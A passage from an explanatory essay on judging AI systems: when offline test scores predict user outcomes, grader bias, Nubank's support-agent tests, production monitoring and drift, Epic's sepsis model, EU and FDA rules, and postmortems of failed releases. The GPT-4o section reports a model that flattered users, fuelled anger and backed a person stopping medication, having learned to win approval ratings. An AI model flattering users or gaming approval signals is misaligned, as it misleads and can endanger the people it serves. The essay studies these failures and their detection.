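A developer deciding on one change doesn't need the offline score to match users' results. The score could be far too optimistic and still be useful, provided that changes which raise it usually help users. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, separates this claim from three others that people make about a test:

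| Level | What is compared | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single replies | The grader agrees with people about the same replies |
| Cross-system | Different models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | The score and the outcome, measured on the same user |
| Trial | Changes to a product | Past changes, each with its effect on the score and on users |

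Only the last is evidence about which changes a developer can release based on a test score alone. Schultzberg calls it trial-level surrogacy, a term from medical research. Doctors would like to judge a cancer drug by its effect on a blood marker instead of waiting to see who survives. But a marker can be good at predicting which patients will live longer without reliably showing which drugs prolong life.

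A score that is valid at the unit level, meaning that it explains the outcomes of individual users, may still not predict whether a change will help. Suppose a score measures the length of replies, and each change to a chatbot affects users only through length. In some experiments the longer replies help because they contain missing instructions, and in others they get in the way. Length fully explains the effect on users within each experiment, but a developer who knows that the next change lengthens replies still can't tell whether it will help. Conversely, Schultzberg proves that a score can predict the effect of every change without explaining the outcomes of individual users.

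Bean and colleagues compared the performance of three models, not the effects of successive changes to one product, so their results don't settle this question for medical chatbots. The results do show that a model can answer well in a test and still produce much worse results for the people who use it.

### How noise hides the relationship

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a developer needs a log of past changes that records each change's effect on the offline score and its effect on users in an A/B test. Sampling error in these measurements makes the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is.

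In Schultzberg's support-agent example, whose numbers are invented, the log contains 200 changes. Their true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement adds a variance of 1. Their true effects on the resolution rate have a variance of 0.09, and measurement adds another 0.09. If R² is the squared correlation between the true effects, the squared correlation in the log will tend towards

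R² × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = R² × 0.8 × 0.5

With a true R² of 0.6, the log shows 0.24. A developer who took 0.24 at face value might throw away a useful test.

Subtracting the known measurement variances before calculating the correlation removes most of the bias from measurement noise, but the estimate is still quite uncertain. Few teams have run comparable A/B tests on 200 changes, and even with that many, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17 in simulations with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal.

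### Release, reject or test

Under Schultzberg's rule, the developer first chooses how much risk to accept, say 10%. Given a change's test score, the developer releases it without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, and rejects it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. The developer runs an A/B test on every other change.

Calculating these chances requires a model of how the effects are distributed, and Schultzberg uses the simplest, in which both follow a joint normal distribution. In the support-agent example, the predicted effect on the resolution rate of a change that moves the score by x points is then

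0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

Here 0.5 and 0.05 are the average effects of past changes on the score and on users. True effects on users scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. A change that raises the score by 2 points has a predicted effect on users of 0.19, which is 0.88 standard deviations above zero, so it has about a 19% chance of not helping. That chance falls to 10% when the score rises by 2.94 points. The developer therefore releases changes above +2.94, rejects those below −3.02, and tests the rest.

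The thresholds are surprisingly far out. This is a fairly strong relationship by the standards of such scores, and four changes in five still need an A/B test. An even stronger one doesn't remove the need:

| True R² | Release above | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

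A more precise score also lowers the release threshold. With an R² of 0.6, the threshold is 2.94 when the score's standard error is 1 point, 2.36 when it is 0.5, and 5.18 when it is 2.

Only 4.9% of the changes released in the 0.6 row fail to help, because most of them score above the threshold by some margin. That figure assumes the developer knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg estimated it from simulated logs of 200 changes and aimed for a 5% risk, 13% of the logs produced a rule with a risk above 5%. With logs of 100 changes, 20% did.

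The rule limits how often a change fails to help on average, but not how much damage it does. A change that lowers the resolution rate by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that lowers it by five points. The rule also covers only the outcome recorded in the log. If nobody recorded flattery or dangerous advice in past A/B tests, a 10% limit on failed releases doesn't limit either.

### When the grader favours one version

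Suppose a new version really raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The grader passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, except that it doesn't recognise the new version's style quite as well and passes only 87% of its good replies:

| | Truly good | Score if the grader is equally accurate | Score if it misses more good replies from the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
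| New version | 65% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Change | +2.0 | +1.7 | −0.25 |

In the third column the gain shrinks to 1.7 points, which does little harm as long as every comparison shrinks by the same factor. In the last column a real gain of 2 points becomes a loss of 0.25, and adding more test cases would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A grader that gives higher scores to replies like its own, one of the biases mentioned earlier, can produce this kind of difference.

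If the developer knows only that the grader's accuracy could differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured change of −0.25 could reflect a true change anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. People can check whether the accuracy differs by labelling replies from both versions, but reliably telling 90% from 87% takes about 1,770 good replies from each version, by the usual formula. A few hundred labels would not rule out a difference of this size, though they may be enough to build an effective grader, as Gupta and colleagues advise.

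### Which past changes count

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the changes in the log. A team's log may mix small prompt edits with replacements of the whole model, which can create a relationship that exists in neither group. In one of Schultzberg's constructions, the score has no predictive value within either of two groups, but one group does badly on both measures and the other does well on both. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81, even though the score would not help a developer choose between two prompt edits.

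Many logs also leave out changes that failed an offline check, because the team never ran A/B tests on them. The remaining scores cover a narrower range, so the correction for noise can subtract more variance than is left in the data. The estimated correlation between offline scores and A/B results then jumps to 1, although one would expect the narrower range to make it look weaker.

R² can also be overestimated if the score and the user outcome come from the same conversations, because a lucky sample improves both. In a simulation where the errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 0.98. The worst result came from a log in which one change in five belonged to an unrecognised second group, where score and outcome were only weakly linked. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of released changes failed to help, against a promised maximum of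 10%.

Ordinary development habits can also break the assumption. If a team writes ten equally good versions of a prompt and measures each with a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will appear to gain about 1.5 points by luck. A team that picks a change this way can't forecast its effect well from a log of single attempts.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded which ones they clicked. Schultzberg excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views and kept one headline change per test, which left 183 changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get.

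The corrected R² was 0.023. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise does not explain the low value. Under the fitted rule, a headline could be released without an A/B test only if its rating rose by more than 134 points. This was impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change went to an A/B test.

The grader was judging clarity, though, and the experiments measured clicks. A headline that gives away the point of a story is clear, and leaves less reason to click. Some weakness in the relationship was therefore to be expected, and a grader asked to predict clicks might have done better. The result is a useful demonstration that the rule can refuse to act on a precise but irrelevant score. It is also the only test of the rule on real experiments in Schultzberg's analysis, so there is no example yet of the rule correctly releasing anything outside a simulation. (Clicks are a proxy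 too. A publisher who wanted well-informed readers might reasonably prefer the grader's ratings.)

### Auditing the rule

Once a developer starts using the rule, the A/B tests cover only changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. Changes that score higher are released without anyone measuring their effect on users, and these are the cases where a mistake does harm. If developers learn to write changes that raise the grader's score without helping users, the results of the remaining A/B tests may barely change.

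Schultzberg simulated this. In each round the developer considered 150 changes. From the seventh round onwards, true gains of more than 2 points on the score made results worse for users. The developer kept releasing about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them did not help. A statistical monitor on the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

The remedy is to audit some of the changes that the rule would release without an A/B test by running one on them. These changes have to be chosen at random so that they represent the rest. When the developer audited 40% of releases, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began, and the number of harmful releases per run fell from 59 to 23. This added about eight A/B tests a round to the roughly 120 that the rule already required. The audits can run alongside the release,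 so they needn't delay it.

### Nubank's five support agents

Nubank claims to have a test score that does predict results with customers. Gupta and colleagues report A/B tests of five support agents. Their main outcome is a version of the net promoter score, in which customers say right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. The score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without a human. All figures are in points:

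| Agent | Promoter score relative to human experts | Gain in promoter score | Gain in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explainer | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

Some of these gains are very large, partly because the starting point was low. The first card-delivery agent could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a human. The published table gives no sample sizes or margins of error, but a gain of 37 points doesn't take much data to detect. If 60% of respondents are enthusiasts and 20% are critics, about 75 survey responses per version are enough, while a gain of 5 points takes about 4,000. In a post on Nubank's blog, Gupta and Braithwaite complain that few customers answer the traditional survey and that the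 answers arrive days late, which is why the company surveys customers immediately and also has a model grade every conversation.

The promoter score for an AI agent covers only the conversations that the agent handled. If 60 of 100 customers are happy with the agent and 40 are not, its score is 20. If a new version transfers 30 of the unhappy customers to human staff, the score rises to 71 even if the agent's answers are no better. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and later versions of the card-delivery agent learned to detect frustrated customers and transfer them. That agent's self-service rate rose by 29 points at the same time, so transfers can't account for most of its improvement. Transfers could account for more of the improvement in debt management, where the self-service rate barely changed.

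Three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each of five criteria to calibrate the graders for the card-delivery agent, and the majority label was used. An automatic optimiser then rewrote the grading instructions using the analysts' written reasons. On held-back test examples, accuracy rose from 58% to 73% for the grader that checks whether the agent looked up delivery data, and from 69% to 89% for the one that checks whether it asked for a full address. The published margin of error for the 89% figure is zero, but it covers only variation between repeated runs on the same examples. This grader was tested on 27 examples (30% of 90), and getting 24 of them right is compatible with a true accuracy between 71% and 98%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 78%.

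A grader accuracy of 73% is low for release decisions. If the grader's false positive and false negative rates are equal, a true change of 10 points appears as a change of 4.6 points. Its error rates could also differ considerably between versions.

The claim that offline scores predict results is based on a plot of the card-delivery agent's versions, numbered V0 to V10. For each version, the plot shows how much the average failure rate measured by the graders and the promoter score changed from V0. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but do not give a coefficient in their discussion. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in promoter score, while V6 improved little on either measure.

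Nubank's plot has at most ten points, leaving out the baseline. Even a correlation of 0.8 among ten independent points would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, and these points are not independent, because later versions kept features that earlier ones had introduced. Two measures that both improve over time will correlate even if the offline score is useless for judging the next step. If four successive changes improve the offline score by 6, 2, 6 and 2 points and the customers' score by 2, 6, 2 and 6, the correlation between the step-by-step gains is −1. Measured from the starting point, as in Nubank's plot, the total gains are 6, 8, 14 and 16 for the offline score and 2, 8, 10 and 16 for the customers' score, and their correlation is 0.92. V6 is some evidence against this explanation, since a steady upward trend would not have produced it.

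Nubank's set of versions also has two of the faults Schultzberg warns about. Nubank used the same graders to screen out unpromising versions before any customer saw them, and the versions mix new tools, new instructions and a change of model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The relationship between graded failures and promoter scores also varies from one agent to another. For the debt-management agent, graded failures fell by only 3.5 points and the promoter score rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points and the promoter score rose by 4.5. The graders differ between agents, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who used one agent's record to forecast another's gains would have been badly wrong.

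Nubank's data do support the more modest claim that its graders can tell a weak agent from a much better one. For example, the version that switched to GPT-5 had fewer failures on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. It is much less clear whether the graders can pick the better of two similar versions, which is the choice teams with mature products mostly have to make.

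Nubank uses offline scores to decide what to test on customers. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), a talk by the head of the simulation company Snowglobe and a Nubank engineer, describes running agents against simulated customers before any A/B test. The speakers say this let Nubank compare 12 open models in parallel and saved six weeks of live experiments, although A/B tests of the chosen models were still running. They also report a high correlation between simulation and production, again without a figure. This correlation is between graders' scores for simulated conversations and their scores for real ones, so it would stay high even if the scores didn't reflect what customers wanted.

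The failure of simulated patients in the study by Bean and colleagues is a reason for caution here, though asking where a bank card is is much simpler than describing an illness, and Nubank can compare its simulated customers with real ones. Using simulation scores to choose candidates for an A/B test is also safer than using them to decide what to release, because the A/B test can still expose a bad candidate that scored well. But if a good candidate is rejected, no customer tries it, and Nubank won't discover the mistake unless it occasionally A/B tests rejected candidates too.

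## Monitoring systems after release

After releasing a new version, a developer has no comparison group unless it keeps some users on the old one. It has to judge the system from records of ordinary use, and the most informative records often arrive last.

### What a developer can see

When a bank uses a model to flag card fraud, it immediately sees the inputs (the amount, the shop, the time) and the model's output. Complaints about wrongly blocked payments come in over the next few days. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank may not find out until the customer disputes the charge weeks later.

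Inputs and outputs cover every payment but don't show whether the model was right. Complaints are better evidence of that, and sometimes reveal a fault before the developer notices it, but they come only from people who spotted a problem and reported it. Some outcomes can't be observed. For example, a lender that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its repayment records cover only the people it accepted.

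The usual software alarms, for crashes and slow responses, don't help much with AI systems. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine learning system can stay online and return valid-looking answers while their quality falls. An agent can also make needless tool calls or take an unsafe action on the way to a correct final answer, so the developer has to record its steps too.

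### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between an input and its correct answer. A fixed model's overall error rate is

Σ P(x) × e(x)

where e(x) is the chance that it is wrong about input x. Feature drift changes only P(x), so a model that is right about every input stays right. An imperfect model may do worse, like the chatbot described earlier that was weaker on personal advice, or better, if people ask more of the questions it handles well.

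Concept drift changes e(x) itself. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a chatbot that correctly promised refunds on day 20 is now wrong, even if customers ask the same questions. Likewise, a model that correctly put a borrower's risk of default at 5% is wrong once the real risk is 8%, although the lender might approve the loan either way.

A developer who monitors only the inputs will miss the new refund policy and may get an alarm about a harmless rise in delivery questions. Yet feature drift is among the properties that Naveed and colleagues found teams monitor most, while only two of their 94 sources cover concept drift. (More of them compare predictions with later outcomes, which should also reveal concept drift eventually.)

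The way a company records its data can change too, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, emphasise. One of their examples is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. With invented numbers, 10% of subscribers listened to nothing last month, and 40% of those will leave, compared with 5% of the rest. Then the share recorded as inactive jumps to 55%:

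| | Before | People listen less | Half the listening records are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Share of these who leave | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| Share of all subscribers who leave | 8.5% | 24% | 8.5% |

The model's inputs look the same whether people are listening less or records of their listening have been lost. If people are listening less, the model is still right about each group, and the company's problem is that its customers are leaving. If records have been lost, the model will wrongly predict that many loyal customers will leave, and somebody needs to repair the data.

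### Estimating accuracy before the answers arrive

The streaming company could wait to see who leaves, but that takes 37 days in the data Leest and colleagues used. Developers who can't wait often estimate current accuracy from older cases with known outcomes.

Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. In the example above, each inactive subscriber in the old data would count 5.5 times and each active one 0.5 times. This works if people really listen less, but not if the records are lost, because it assumes that 40% of those recorded as inactive will still leave. Optimal transport matches current cases to old ones and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same, so it fails if people really listen less.

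Leest and colleagues measured both weaknesses on the streaming data by using each method to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of leavers it catches. When behaviour changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When records went missing, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05.

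They proposed in October 2026 reproducing both kinds of change on the old data. The developer first finds out what broke, using records that data pipelines often already keep, such as whether each database lookup succeeded and how old the stored listening totals were. The developer then damages the old data in the same way. If 60% of recent records lack the user's age, the developer deletes ages from the old data at that rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. Next, the developer weights the old cases to match today's users, using only variables that the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, the developer runs the model on the altered data and scores its predictions against the known outcomes.

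The developer estimates how much repairing a fault would help by running the test again without that fault and taking the difference between the two scores.

They tested the method on twelve public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift and on records of streaming subscriptions, trip durations and loans. The data already contained differences between populations or periods, and the researchers added missing values, out-of-date values and wrong conversions. With missing values, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

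| Method | TableShift | Streaming | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce both changes | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The new method generally did best, though its advantage on the loan data was small. It did worse than assuming no change when the researchers estimated F1 instead of accuracy for loans with missing values. When they estimated the gain from a repair, matching the current population reduced the average error in every reported comparison.

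They also followed a streaming model through twelve weeks with five added faults. In week 6, a failed lookup affected a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have gained little. A wrong payment category mattered much more. An engineer who ranked the faults by number of affected records could easily have started with the lookup.

In week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the method takes its outcomes from old data, so it can't detect when similar customers start to behave differently. Developers need new outcomes to detect this change, which is called concept drift.

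The experiments so far have also tested the method under rather favourable conditions. The researchers added the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they assumed that the developer had correctly identified each one. Errors grew when some faults went unidentified. Nobody has yet reported using the method in a live product, and the experiments cover tables of data, not conversations. Chatbot developers mostly have to rely on graders that read what the system wrote.

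### When most alarms are false

If 10 in every 100,000 conversations contain a failure, a million conversations contain 100. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90 | 10 |
| No failure | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right about 99.9% of conversations. In general, if p is the share of conversations with a failure, s the share of failures caught and f the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

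ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching every failure would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8% to only 9%. Cutting the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, because nearly all conversations are harmless and even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms.

At 100 million conversations a day, the monitor would raise about 109,000 alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 450 people working eight-hour days. A developer can have a slower, more careful grader check the flagged conversations first. If that grader keeps 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms, people are left with 81 real failures and 50 false alarms to check per million conversations. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a conversation that confuses one grader is likely to confuse another.

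The total number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether failures are becoming more common. If the true failure rate doubles, alarms rise from about 1,090 to 1,180 per million conversations. They rise by about as much if the failure rate stays the same but the monitor starts flagging 0.11% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, perhaps because users have taken up a new subject. To tell these cases apart, people have to read some of the flagged conversations. In a random sample of 200, they would expect to find about 17 real failures before the rise, 31 if failures had doubled, and 15 if only false alarms had increased.

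### Sampling, human review and privacy

To find failures the monitor missed, the developer also needs to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. In the example, only one in 100,000 of these contains a failure, so a reviewer who read 1,000 would have a 1% chance of finding any. A more practical method is to give the monitor conversations known to contain failures and count how many it catches, but this only tests for failures the developer already knows about.

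A random sample works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If 1% of replies are wrong, 1,000 randomly chosen replies will contain about ten wrong ones, enough for a rough estimate of the rate and some examples to study.

Naveed and colleagues found that software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still investigate the alarms and choose what to monitor. The difficulty their sources mention most often is working out which part of a system caused a fault. A wrong answer from a support chatbot may come from the model, an outdated help page or a failed search, and an alarm about the answer alone doesn't show which. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills come up almost as often. Badly set alarm thresholds can also cause alert fatigue, where staff see so many useless alarms that they stop paying attention.

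Privacy limits monitoring, because an employee or contractor reviewing conversations may read what someone told a chatbot in confidence. Sending conversations to an outside monitoring service can also break a company's own privacy rules. Removing names and account numbers helps, but it can make it impossible to connect a conversation with later events, such as a disputed charge or a second request for help. Deleting logs after a few days causes the same problem when those events happen weeks later.

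### How much evidence there is that monitoring works

For their review, published in November 2026, Naveed and colleagues searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google. After removing duplicates they had 6,860 results. They kept 60 of these and found 34 more by following citations, which gave 37 academic sources and 57 others, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Sixteen of the 94 sources report on practices and difficulties. The other 78 present an approach or a tool:

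| Evidence that the approach works | Academic | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The overall figure of 9 in 78 is low partly because the review included many product websites, which rarely publish evaluations of any kind. Among the academic sources, a third of the approaches had an evaluation in live production. But the reviewers had already excluded methods without evidence of real-world use, so the 45 approaches with no evaluation are ones that companies use or sell.

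Vendors tend to cite usage figures as evidence that their tools work. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise that it has monitored over 10 billion predictions. Neither number measures how many failures the tools caught or missed. Researchers who ran evaluations mostly measured technical qualities such as detection accuracy and speed, and rarely whether monitoring improved results for the business or its users.

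### Epic's sepsis model

Many hospitals in the United States adopted a sepsis prediction model before outsiders had properly checked it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

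The system caught 843 cases, and about 12% of its alarms were right, compared with about 7% expected from alarms raised at random. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so it raised 38 alarms for each patient a warning might have helped.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by using signs of what staff are already doing. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after staff had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals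 or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong. This was a problem of construct validity more than drift, and a hospital that monitored the model against Epic's definition might never have noticed it.

Michigan was only one hospital system, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays. The average AUC was 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

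Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. They set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
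|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Visits with an alarm in which the patient developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and its AUC was in line with or above what Epic had reported, but most alarms were still false. If each high score counted as a separate alarm, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or miss most cases.

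Some doubts remain about these results. The researchers left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet, and the model isn't reliable without one. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The researchers did not test whether the model reduced deaths. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one.

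### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use such systems must also monitor them and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

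The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amendments, providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

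The status of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert lists them as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and these two articles are in another chapter. But Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably have little practical effect until it applies. Medical device manufacturers already have to monitor their products and report incidents under separate EU law.

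In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices under its general rules for devices. Manufacturers must report within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals also have reporting duties. The FDA can order further surveillance of particular devices, but no general rule requires every manufacturer to keep measuring its model's accuracy in use. The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, so not every hospital prediction model counts as a device.

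Incident reports are better at revealing a broken pump than a prediction model's errors. If a sepsis model gives no warning about a patient who later dies, staff may have no reason to connect the death with the software. The Michigan researchers found the 1,709 missed cases only by comparing the model's scores with what happened in every hospital stay.

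## What published accounts of failed releases show

After a bad release, some developers publish a postmortem, an account of what failed and why. OpenAI and Anthropic have written detailed ones, so outsiders can compare pre-release test results with what users found afterwards.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from past conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

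The updated ChatGPT model complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

The offline scores had generally looked good, especially those for behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B result was probably weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which its A/B tests also measure. A model that had learned to win approval without becoming more useful would do well in both training and the A/B test.

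None of the tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either. Some of them worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those impressions, but released it because the trial users had responded well.

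The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, began the rollback on Monday and finished it about a day later.

OpenAI's explanation is still partly a hypothesis. OpenAI first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. A few days later, it published a longer account that added the interaction between changes, but only as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". OpenAI could test this directly by retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring the flattery, but it did not report doing so.

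### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Four months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem this time to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that deliver the models, not to the trained networks.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

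Misrouting even 0.8% of requests can affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a programmer who sent 50 would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of at least one misrouted request. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period did have at least one. The chances weren't independent, though, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". A user who had reached the wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

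The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

Engineers introduced the third fault while repairing an older one. In December 2024 they had found that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable next token when the temperature was zero, and had added a workaround. Two steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could give different results for which token was the most probable. In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on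 how many requests a server was processing together and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. It says it missed these faults partly because it relied on noisy evaluations, and partly because Claude tends to recover from isolated mistakes and still give a correct final answer.

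An invented example gives an idea of how little an average score could have revealed. Suppose the wrong servers cut the pass rate on some test from 70% to 50%. By the formula used earlier for separate samples, a developer would need:

| Where the developer runs the test | Fall in pass rate | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All servers, 0.8% of requests misrouted | 0.16 points | about 1.3 million |
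| All servers, 16% of requests misrouted | 3.2 points | about 3,300 |
| Only the wrong servers | 20 points | about 90 |

Ninety tasks are easy to run, but only a developer who already suspected the long-context servers would think of sending them ordinary requests. Counting the short requests that arrived at those servers might have been enough to detect this fault, without grading any answers.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may look at conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures they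 were trying to reproduce.

Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the correction did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September. It removed the third fault from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after noticing user complaints that matched the fault, from Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

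### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

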